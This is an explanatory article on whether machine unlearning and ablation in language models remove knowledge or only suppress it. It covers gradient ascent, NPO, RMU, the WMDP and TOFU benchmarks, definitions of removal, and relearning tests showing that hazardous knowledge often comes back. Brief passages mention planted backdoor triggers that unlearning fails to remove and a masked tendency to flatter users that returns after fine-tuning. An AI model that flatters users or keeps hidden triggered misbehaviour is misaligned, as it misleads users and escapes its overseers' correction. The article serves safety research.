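# Suppression versus removal: whether knowledge and values can be recovered after unlearning and ablation in language models

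## How training, unlearning and ablation change a language model

Machine unlearning means training a language model further so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. In ablation, a related technique from research on the inner workings of models, a researcher switches off one part of a model and looks at what fails. Both leave the model unable to do something it could do before, and it is at first unclear whether the ability is gone or is still there but blocked.

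In *Who's Harry Potter?*, an early example of unlearning, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) set out to make Llama2-7b, a language model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter novels. The original model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the model after unlearning completed it with "a talking cat and a dragon". The probability that "magic" would come next after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero, to four decimal places, after 120 steps of unlearning. The original training took more than 184,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor), and the unlearning took about one. Scores on common tests barely changed. For example, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, fell from 57.7% to 56.0%.

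*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples of the same model readily describing Harry Potter when asked in Russian, even though the books appear to be gone by these measures. This looks like suppression, where the information is still in the model but does not show under ordinary testing. Removal would mean that the model no longer holds the information. The same treatment could cause either, depending on what it changes in the model.

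### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple, connected units loosely modelled on brain cells. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers that the units produce while the model processes a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda describes activations as representing features, which are properties of the input, and weights as computing later features from earlier ones. One of Nanda's examples of a feature is that a text is an excerpt from Harry Potter.

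The names of Harry's friends must be stored in the weights, since nothing else in the model lasts from one question to the next. They appear in the activations only when the input makes them relevant. A treatment can therefore suppress a fact by keeping it out of the activations, without changing most of the weights that used to produce it.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a feed-forward block (often called an MLP), which works on each word separately. The heads and the feed-forward block add their outputs to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that later layers take as input.

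In pretraining, the first and by far the most expensive stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the right tokens more likely. The quantity it reduces is the loss:

$$\ell(x,y;\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ is all the model's weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to text $y$ after text $x$. The loss is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ step by step to reduce the loss.

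Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples show the wanted output. Reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward, for instance because human raters prefer them, and has no fixed target text. Both methods start from the pretrained weights and everything encoded in them.

### Training a model to forget

Unlearning starts with a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples on which its behavior should stay the same. One sure way to achieve this is to retrain the model from scratch without the forget set. This is too expensive for a large model, but researchers do it on a small scale to get a comparison model that was never trained on the forget set.

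The unlearning methods that take less compute share a common form, which Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write as a weighted sum in their survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. The sum combines a removal loss for the target, an ordinary loss on the retain set and, in some methods, a penalty for differing from the original model. The penalty favours the smallest change that removes the target. The methods differ mainly in the removal loss.

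Gradient ascent runs training backwards. If $L_f$ is the average ordinary loss on the forget set $D_f$, the method minimises its negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = -L_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the text to be forgotten, which is meant to undo the earlier training. But most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a line in which Harry Potter introduces himself with "My name is". Penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" there would damage its grasp of the phrase "my name is" without removing its knowledge of the books. And if training does make "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, "Hermione" becomes more likely.

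Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that an example the model already fails keeps changing the weights as strongly as before, so each step moves the model further from its starting point. The model loses general ability and begins to produce gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. People who use the method tend to stop it early, but the right moment varies from case to case.

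Gradient difference adds a counterweight, the average loss $L_r$ on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -L_f(\theta) + \alpha\, L_r(\theta)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much weight the retain set gets, and when it is zero the method is gradient ascent again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, adjust this coefficient until the model does badly on the forget set. Their main results include only runs in which the model loses no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained questions. Without such a limit, general damage to the model could pass for unlearning.

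Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose for collapse. They adapted it from a fine-tuning method that raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. NPO keeps only the lowering half and treats the whole forget set as rejected answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

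The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before treatment, and $\beta$ is a setting. This loss cannot fall below zero. If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, each example contributes the same update as in gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start, $r$ and the multiplier are both one. With $\beta = 1$, once an answer has dropped to a hundredth of its original probability, the multiplier is about 0.02, so the example barely changes the weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the multiplier approaches one and the method becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

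The brake depends on one thing, how probable the unwanted answer still is. What the weights hold does not enter into it.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on activations instead of answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced an early form of it under the name CUT. In the now usual form, which *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) sets out, training pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction and holds those for retain-set text near their old values:

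$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\big\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\big\|h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one chosen layer, $u$ a random vector of length one and $c$ a scaling factor. The early version took its direction from the contrast between prompts that call the model a novice in a subject and prompts that call it an expert. When hazardous text comes in, the later layers receive something close to noise and cannot build an answer from it. Li and colleagues found it was enough to change the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it, so every other layer keeps its original weights and whatever they encode.

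These four losses measure the model's answers or activations on sample texts, not the information in its weights. A change that erases a fact can therefore have the same loss as one that only keeps the model from retrieving it. Deeb and Roger point out that researchers have used "unlearning" for both.

### Switching parts off

To ablate a component of a model, a researcher runs the model on an input, replaces the component's value partway through, and lets the run continue. This involves no training. The component can be a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a direction in the activations. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) measures a component's importance as the gap in performance between the model with it and the model without it.

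"Without it" needs a definition, because the later layers have to receive some value. If $A(x)$ is the component's normal output on input $x$, the common choices are

$$A(x)\to 0, \qquad A(x)\to \mathbb{E}\,[A(X')], \qquad A(x)\to A(X')$$

where $X'$ is another input drawn at random. These are zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation. Zero sounds like the neutral choice and often is not. A component may never output anything near zero in normal running, in which case a zero is itself a strong and odd signal, as *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes in a study that cut connections to take out a behaviour. Since all components share the residual stream, the oddity can upset later parts that had nothing wrong with them. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zeroing the more aggressive method for this reason, and found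 that a cut-down model needed more of its components to keep performing well when zeros stood in for the rest.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that ablating a component can do harm. Deletion removes information that the component carried, and spoofing passes false information to later layers. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant value that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. They tested it on GPT-2-small, an old, small model, using sentences that the model had to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore came from spoofing, so a wrong answer after zeroing a component is weak evidence that the component stored the answer.

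Projecting out a direction is a finer cut. Many researchers think that models represent features as directions in the space of activations, so that the strength of a feature is how far the activation extends along its direction. To take the feature out, one subtracts that part:

$$h' = h - \langle h, v\rangle\, v$$

where $v$ is the direction, with length one. If an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the feature lies along the first, the result is (0, 4). Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, apply the same formula to many directions at once as a step in an unlearning method of their own.

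When a researcher makes these substitutions during a run, the weights do not change, so the old behaviour returns once the intervention ends. This kind of ablation blocks a behaviour without removing what produces it, and it can show which parts of the model the behaviour depends on. Permanently deleting a component's weights destroys what that component held, but nothing stored elsewhere in the model.

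### Training in a new behaviour

A developer can train a model to prefer a new answer instead of directly making the old one less likely. Eldan and Russinovich did this in the Harry Potter case. They replaced distinctive names in the books with generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"), recorded how the original model continued the altered text, and fine-tuned it to continue the real text in the same way. They rejected the shortcut of replacing the model's internal code for "Harry" with that of a name like "Jon", because anyone could have asked about Jon and translated the answer back.

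A cruder version trains the model to say that it does not know. Deeb and Roger also test training on wrong answers. Developers also fine-tune models on demonstrations or human ratings to shape broad conduct, such as courtesy or declining harmful requests. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that such training discourages a model from using an unwanted capability on common inputs but leaves the capability intact. Whether this is true of facts and whether it is true of dispositions, the standing tendencies to behave one way or another, are separate questions.

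### What the benchmarks measure

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of several thousand four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues built it as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. To avoid publishing any, they wrote questions about material that is closely related to it or leads up to it. A model that guesses at random scores 25%. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the hazardous knowledge. This is reasonable for a model that hasn't undergone unlearning. After unlearning, the inference assumes that the knowledge was removed rather than blocked, but a model with blocked knowledge would also score 25%.

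Researchers usually check whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of school, university and professional subjects that serves as a rough measure of general knowledge. Li and colleagues used the early form of RMU to lower the model Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Scores on the related MMLU subjects of virology and computer security fell much more than this average. The overall loss can also be larger. When Xiao and colleagues applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, accuracy on a filtered set of the biosecurity questions fell from 64.0% to 26.7%, and the MMLU score fell from 65.1% to 45.5%.

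Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) instead used invented knowledge in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of 200 made-up authors with 20 questions and answers about each. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all 200, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors do not exist, the model cannot have learned about them in pretraining. The researcher can therefore easily make a comparison model that never saw the forgotten authors, by fine-tuning a second copy of the original model on only the others. This control has helped to make TOFU what *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models. However, the model has only recently learned these facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger warn that tests on such facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

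TOFU also measures the probabilities a model assigns to answers. Maini and colleagues describe an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model stops giving the right answer but still assigns it the same probability as before. For each question, they therefore compute how probable wrong answers are relative to a paraphrase of the right one. They then test statistically whether the distribution of these ratios differs from that of a model never trained on the material to be forgotten. None of the four methods they tried, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, both passed this test and left the model usable. NPO with a retain loss later did both, and with some tuning it passed even when half of the fictitious authors had to be forgotten.

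Maini and colleagues study only the unlearning of facts about people. They set aside what they call behaviour-level unlearning, though they remark that aligning a model with human values could take that form. Whether unlearning values removes them or only blocks them bears on the larger claim that a model can know what people value without caring about it. One argument for that claim is that an intervention can knock out either the knowledge or the motivation and spare the other. But if the part that no longer shows in the model's behaviour is still in its weights, the experiment shows only that the two can be blocked separately, not that either could exist without the other.

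## Definitions of removal and suppression

It is hard to say whether a model still has something "in its weights", because no single weight stores a name or a date. Researchers have defined removal by how much information remains in the weights, by how the model compares with one retrained without the data, and by how much training the model needs to relearn what was removed. These definitions usually lead to the same conclusion, but not always.

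The same type of method can be classed as either removal or suppression. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, treats gradient ascent as the typical removal method because it changes the weights. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) classes it as suppression because it works on output probabilities. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes the two by target, with removal methods aimed at the influence of training data on the weights and suppression methods aimed at the model's outputs. But a method can aim at removal and only achieve suppression, so the definition has to concern the outcome.

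### Information left in the weights

Deeb and Roger start from the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. It began in 1948. Suppose that in another world it began in 1949, and someone there trained a model on text that said so, then applied the same unlearning. If the unlearning removes the answer, nobody can tell from the final weights which world a model came from. The weights will still differ because training involves chance, but the differences will be unrelated to the year.

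Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning process. Then $U$ fully removes the answer if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely beforehand, the answer is worth one bit. Weights from which an expert could always work out the year hold the whole bit, and weights that leave the expert guessing hold none. If the best possible inspection gives the right year nine times in ten, with errors equally likely either way, a little over half a bit remains.

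Removal, in this sense, does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. Nothing computed from the weights can contain more information about the year than the weights do, so one reliable method of extracting the year disproves removal. A failed attempt does not prove removal, because the method may have been poor.

The model's own output is one such attempt, and Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, proved how badly it can fail. In its last step a language model turns its final activations into a score for each possible token, and the scores into probabilities. Only differences between scores matter. With two tokens, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. If some direction in the activations adds the same amount to every score, the answer can vary along that direction without any effect on the output. Under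 certain assumptions about noise, the theorem gives two bounds:

$$I(S;Z\mid C)\le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S;R)\ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the sensitive answer, $Z$ the output token, $C$ the text so far and $R$ the final activation. The average position along the direction for a given answer is $\mu_S$, $N(\mu_S)$ measures how widely those averages spread, and $\tau^2$ is the noise around them. How unevenly the direction moves the scores is measured by $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the output contains no information about the answer, but the activations can hold as much as before because the second bound does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

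To look for this in practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder on the activations at each layer, using part of the forget set, and tested it on the rest. One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. After NPO, the model output 2004, but a decoder three layers before the end output 2005. Models treated with two other methods output 2001 and 2000, but their decoders also output 2005.

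A decoder of this kind can disprove removal by finding the information in a model's activations, but failing to find it does not prove that the information was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that simple decoders find little in models treated with RMU, although people can still get the hazardous answers from them with other prompts.

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the definition has limits. It covers only facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone who knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning the exact date would not change that. The definition also does not fit skills such as programming, which have no single answer to use as $Y$. Nobody can rerun history with a different founding date, so researchers have to estimate the quantity indirectly, for instance by retraining on some of the forgotten facts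 and testing on others.

### Agreement with a retrained model

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for an older definition. If $D$ is the training data and $F$ the forget set, the standard is a model trained from scratch on what remains, $R = D \setminus F$. Two training runs on the same data produce different weights, so the definition compares distributions over models:

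$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

where $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning and $\Theta_R$ the retrained one. As Xu and colleagues stress, agreement on some finite list of prompts does not amount to this equality. A relaxed version allows a small distance between the distributions, and researchers may measure the distance in weights or in behaviour. Measuring it in behaviour weakens the definition a good deal, because models with identical outputs can relearn at different speeds.

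The definition has the awkward consequence that unlearning data also means removing any improvement the model gained from it. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions produced by another company's model, and later has to unlearn them. The model could no longer reproduce any of the solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them. A model retrained without the solutions would lack that improvement, so unlearning must remove it too. Yoon and colleagues accept this, arguing that a method that keeps the improvement may be useful but does not count as unlearning.

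The definition can also require less than people expect. A model retrained without the Harry Potter novels would probably still know who Harry's best friends are, from reviews and fan pages. A treatment that makes the model name a talking cat and a dragon instead goes further than the definition requires. So does training a model to refuse every question on a subject when the retrained model would have answered some of them.

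Many requests do not identify any training data. Yoon and colleagues observe that someone who asks a developer to make a model "forget Stephen King" could mean his life, his novels, quotations from them or the films. WMDP specifies subjects, and the relevant knowledge could come from any number of unknown documents. Yoon and colleagues would use another word for such cases, but changing the word does not settle whether the model has lost the knowledge.

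There is a close relation between retraining and information. The retrained model depends only on the retained data and chance. If unlearning matches it exactly, then

$$I(\Theta';Y\mid R)=0$$

which means that the weights hold no information about the answer beyond what the retained data already give. The converse does not hold. Replacing every weight with a random number would remove the information as well, and nobody would mistake the result for a retrained model.

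### The cost of relearning

Under the third, practical definition, a model has lost something if relearning it takes as much training as learning it the first time. If relearning takes less training, the difference is called savings, and some of the original must have survived.

Deeb and Roger object that relearning time has no reliable baseline. If a fact returns after 50 steps of fine-tuning, is that quick? The cost of the original learning is a poor guide, because the model first met the fact during pretraining, perhaps when it could barely form a sentence. A model that is already fluent can learn a new fact far more cheaply. The fair comparison is with a never-trained model that is otherwise as capable:

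$$\text{savings} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{unlearned}}}{n_{\text{never}}}$$

where each $n$ is the number of steps needed to reach the same accuracy. If the never-trained model needs 500 steps, savings are 90%. If it also needs 50, they are zero, however quick 50 steps may look.

A fact may not have been removed even if a model needs as many steps to relearn it as a never-trained model needs to learn it. Some methods are designed to make fine-tuning slow or difficult, and a model treated this way might need more steps than a never-trained one even though its weights still contain the fact.

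### Cases where the definitions disagree

| Case | Information in the weights | Match with a retrained model | Cost of relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact behind an output filter | Present | No | None, once the filter is off |
| A scrambled fact, with its key elsewhere in the weights | Present | Not in weights, possibly in outputs | Possibly as high as for a never-trained model |
| A deleted fact that follows from others | Present, unless one discounts what the retained data imply | Yes | Low, and as low for a never-trained model |
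| A deleted skill that is quick to learn | Not defined | Yes | Low, and as low for a never-trained model |

An output filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the fact it blocks is suppressed under any of the definitions, provided that one tests the model without the filter.

The scrambled fact can be coded as 0 for 1948 and 1 for 1949, with a key of 0 or 1 chosen by coin toss. One part of the model stores the key. Another stores a 1 if the year and the key differ and a 0 if they match. Neither part alone gives any information about the year, but the two together determine it. Someone who examined the model one layer at a time would find nothing, and fine-tuning might never find the right combination. The relearning test would then count the fact as removed, although the model still stored all of it. This is a thought experiment, and current unlearning methods have no obvious reason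 to scramble facts this way. A milder version is easier to imagine, and Deeb and Roger concede that their test could miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model.

An example that Yoon and colleagues give for a different purpose illustrates the third case. If a developer deletes every statement that Paris is the capital of France, but leaves statements that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that it is in the capital of France, a model can still infer that Paris is the capital. A model retrained without the deleted statements could make the same inference, so the unlearning has succeeded by the retraining standard, even though it doesn't satisfy someone who wanted the model not to know the capital of France.

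Almost any competent model can learn from a handful of examples to reply only in capital letters. The immediate return of this skill after unlearning is therefore not evidence that any of it survived.

For facts, the most defensible definition of removal is that the weights hold no information about the fact beyond what the retained data imply. The amount of training needed to relearn a fact is evidence about whether it was removed, but doesn't define removal. This evidence is worth little without a comparison to a model that was never trained on the fact.

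### Degrees between blocked and absent

Most real treatments fall somewhere between a filter and complete erasure. The possibilities can be put in order, starting with the one that leaves the most intact:

1. Blocked at the output. The model works out the answer, and a filter or the last layers keep it from appearing, as with the year of the stag party.
2. Redirected inside. Changed earlier layers send the processing off course, as after RMU, while the later layers are intact.
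3. Dormant in the weights. The weights that encode the fact are still there, but ordinary inputs no longer bring them into play.
4. Partly damaged. Training has overwritten some of what encoded the fact, so it comes back incompletely, or more slowly than a dormant fact would.
5. Absent. The model is in the same position as one that never had the fact.

The first three are suppression and the last is removal. Partial damage, such as leaving half a bit of information about the founding year, mixes the two. Reading the activations can show that a fact is blocked at the output, but not whether a fact is dormant or absent.

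In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to place 12 unlearning methods between these extremes. They worked with image classifiers that had to forget a whole class of pictures (birds in one dataset, petrol pumps in another). They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at once, to find features specific to the class to be forgotten. Switching these features off in a model that had not undergone unlearning cut accuracy on that class by more than 80 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one.

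They then showed the same picture to the original and the treated model and pushed each chosen feature in the treated model towards its original value:

$$\hat{h}_j = h^{\text{unl}}_j + \alpha\,\big(h^{\text{orig}}_j - h^{\text{unl}}_j\big)$$

The forgotten class counted as suppressed if the rest of the treated model recognised the bird after restoration. For eight of the 12 methods, restoration raised accuracy on the forgotten class above 80% in at least one layer, on both datasets. Training on random labels, for example, had reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, and restoration raised it to 100% in all three layers tested. Accuracy stayed at 0% throughout for EU-K, a method that resets whole layers.

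One of the eight was retraining itself. Jang and colleagues took a model pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned it on everything except the forgotten class, birds. Its accuracy on birds was 0% before restoration and between 95.7% and 99.6% after. They conclude that features from pretraining had persisted. Yet by the retraining standard, the model has perfectly unlearned the forgotten fine-tuning pictures, since it was never trained on them. The two conclusions are compatible if the forget set covers only those pictures and not any birds in the pretraining data.

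The test also strongly favors recovery. Jang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, so a feature with an original value of 3 and a treated value of 1 ends up at 21. Because the signal comes from the original model, a high score shows that the later layers still turn bird features into the answer "bird", but not that the treated model can form those features from a picture. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because resetting the layers that read the features would produce it even if earlier layers still responded to birds. The results are good evidence that a model with 0% accuracy can still have much of its machinery intact, but weaker evidence about where any one method belongs in the order.

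### Masked and lost dispositions

A disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users, has no right answer to look for in the weights. A model could lose the tendency and still know how flattery works, or have the tendency and never show it. For example, people sometimes plant training examples that make a model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often failed to remove such behaviour.

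Philosophers have mostly used glass to study this problem. On the simplest account, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the standard counterexample of a glass in protective packing, which would not break if struck but seems just as fragile as before. Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of The Colors*, explains that when a glass cup shatters, a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many more bonds break. Packing inside the cup prevents the deformation, so only the first few bonds break. Johnston calls this masking. The cup keeps the constituting basis of its fragility, his term for the internal features that would cause it to break if nothing interfered.

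A disposition is lost when its basis is gone. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) gives the example of glassblowers who heat-treat a new joint to make it less fragile. The treatment changes the glass itself, unlike protective packing, which can be taken away afterwards. *Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird, 2004) draws the same contrast with an irascible man who is trying not to lose his temper. He stops being irascible for the time being if he takes a drug that changes the state of his brain, but he stays irascible throughout if he just bites his tongue.

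Fine-tuning that only masks flattery would leave the basis for it in the weights, but the mask would be in the weights too, which complicates the comparison with packing. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that an object with a permanent internal block does not have the disposition. Someone whose body makes the enzyme that digests lactose is simply not lactose intolerant, rather than lactose intolerant with a built-in antidote. Much depends on what counts as part of the object. A pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but the pile together with its control rods and a working fail-safe is not. By this reasoning, a model with a lasting block against flattery is not disposed to flatter, whatever else its weights contain.

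Other philosophers accept internal masks. Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, discusses Clarke's example of a boy who was able to run the ball all the way for a touchdown but also tended to drop it, and did drop it. Choi replies that if we allow this, we must also say that healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky and that their ability to fly masks this disposition. Kittle responds that a disposition is fully specified only when its circumstances are included. A metal rod in a kitchen can have the disposition to break when dropped at 10 to 20 degrees above absolute zero without being disposed to break when dropped in the kitchen.

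This approach seems the most useful for language models, because the circumstances can include further training. Handfield and Bird's argument concerns relatively permanent blocks, whereas a block in the weights lasts only until someone trains the model again. A model with masked flattery may not be disposed to flatter users as it stands, but it is disposed to do so after a little fine-tuning, possibly on something unrelated. Almost any model will learn to flatter if the training rewards it, so this disposition is a sign of masking only if the model returns to flattery more readily than a model never trained to flatter learns it.

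## Tests of recovery after unlearning

Psychologists measured memory by relearning long before anyone tried it on a neural network. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and memorised them again. He measured what he had retained by savings, the fraction of the original learning time that he saved when relearning, so a list that took half as long the second time had savings of 0.5.

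Savings can reveal a memory that is too weak for recall. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, describe an experiment in which Ebbinghaus read six lists a fixed number of times and, a day later, timed how long he took to learn them well enough to recite. Lists he had not read the day before took 1,270 seconds on average, or about 32 readings. After eight readings he could hardly have recited them, yet the next day he needed 1,167 seconds, a saving of 8%. After 64 readings he needed 454 seconds, a saving of 64%. Ebbinghaus also used savings to plot his best-known result, the curve of forgetting over time. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, got a similar curve from one person who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists, at delays of 20 minutes to 31 days.

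Psychologists have mostly stopped using the savings measure, and some of the reasons that Murre and Chessa list also apply to language models. People get better at the task itself, which is why Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before he began to record. Similarly, a model trained on quiz questions gets better at quizzes. Savings of 60% are twice savings of 30% only if learning proceeds at a steady rate, which it rarely does in training.

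A more serious problem is that a relearning test may teach the model the facts again. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on the forget set and then asks about the forget set, the model could answer correctly without having retained anything. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an earlier test in which researchers retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books, which contain the answers to some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are. Tests of this kind are still common. For instance, the evaluation in *BLADE* (2026), which proposes a newer unlearning method, includes one more pass through the whole forget set, and the method does worse under it. We can't tell from that result alone whether the model recovered the facts or learned them again.

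Ebbinghaus could compare relearning a list with learning one he had never read. The equivalent for a language model is a comparison with a model never trained on the facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) includes this comparison. Fine-tuning on the forgotten TOFU answers quickly restored them in models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know". A newer method slowed the return, but it did not resist as well as a model retrained without the answers. This comparison is practical only for facts added after pretraining, because repeating pretraining costs too much.

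### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid reteaching by never showing the model the facts they are going to ask about. Their test has five steps:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unconnected events.
2. Divide them at random into two groups, T and V.
3. Apply the unlearning method to both groups.
4. Fine-tune the model on the correct answers to T only.
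5. Ask the model about V.

Suppose the retraining set T includes the year of the first Moon landing, and the held-out set V includes the year the World Health Organization began. Knowing the first date doesn't help a model infer the second. If a model gave neither date after unlearning but gives 1948 for the WHO after retraining on T, then 1948 was still in its weights. The test works because unlearning was applied to both sets. Whatever blocks the answers to T probably also blocks the answers to V, so retraining that removes the block for T may also remove it for V.

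In the main experiments Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. They ran the unlearning on plain sentences and the retraining on multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass merely by disabling one format. They tried six learning rates and up to six passes through T, kept the best result, and averaged over two choices of V. Then they computed

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on }T}{\text{accuracy on }V\text{ of the original model after retraining on }T}$$

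Both models in the fraction receive the same training on T. This deals with the learning-to-learn problem, because any general skill at quizzes gained from T raises both the numerator and the denominator.

With invented numbers, an unlearned model that reaches 66% where the original reaches 75% has a recovery rate of 66/75, or 88%. This is a little generous. On four-choice questions a model that knows nothing gets 25%, so in this example it would already have a recovery rate of 33%. Subtracting the 25% from both scores gives

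$$\frac{66-25}{75-25}=\frac{41}{50}=82\%$$

which is closer to the share of the knowledge that came back.

Deeb and Roger applied the test to gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. Three of their four datasets contain things Llama learned in pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, broad subject areas from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without questions that draw on the same information. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on each of these three datasets. The statistical uncertainty in each accuracy is at most about 5.5 percentage points, which is too small to change this result.

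Deeb and Roger also tested stronger unlearning, because their requirement that the model keep at least 95% of its accuracy on retained questions might have made the unlearning too weak. When they applied RMU to the dataset of years strongly enough to reduce accuracy on retained questions to 25%, retraining on T still restored much of the accuracy on V. They also tested a model that other researchers had treated specifically to make fine-tuning difficult. After a longer search for suitable settings, retraining made it as accurate on V as the original model was after the same training.

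The fourth dataset consists of random birth years for people with randomly generated names. No model could know these from pretraining, so Deeb and Roger taught them by fine-tuning before trying to remove them. As with TOFU, this makes it easy to obtain a model that has never seen the facts. When they trained such a model on T, its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing, and some of that excess is expected from picking the best of many runs. Learning some of the birth years therefore teaches a model almost nothing about the others, so a high score on V after retraining must come from information already in the weights.

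The birthday dataset was the one clear exception to the 88% result. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. If the original model answers nearly every birthday question, a model that was never trained on the birthdays and scores 31.2% would have a recovery rate of about 31%, so these two methods may have removed almost everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that what a model learns in fine-tuning is relatively superficial and easy to reverse, but they tried only one dataset of this kind.

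An experiment with planted facts is evidence against another possible explanation, that the birthdays were still in the model and the test failed to find them. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned only the first half of a model's layers on random birthdays, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half, so unlearning could only hide the birthdays, not remove them. To make the hiding more selective, they used other people's birthdays as the retain set. After unlearning, accuracy was 35% on the forget set and 82% on the retain set. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the forget set to 83%.

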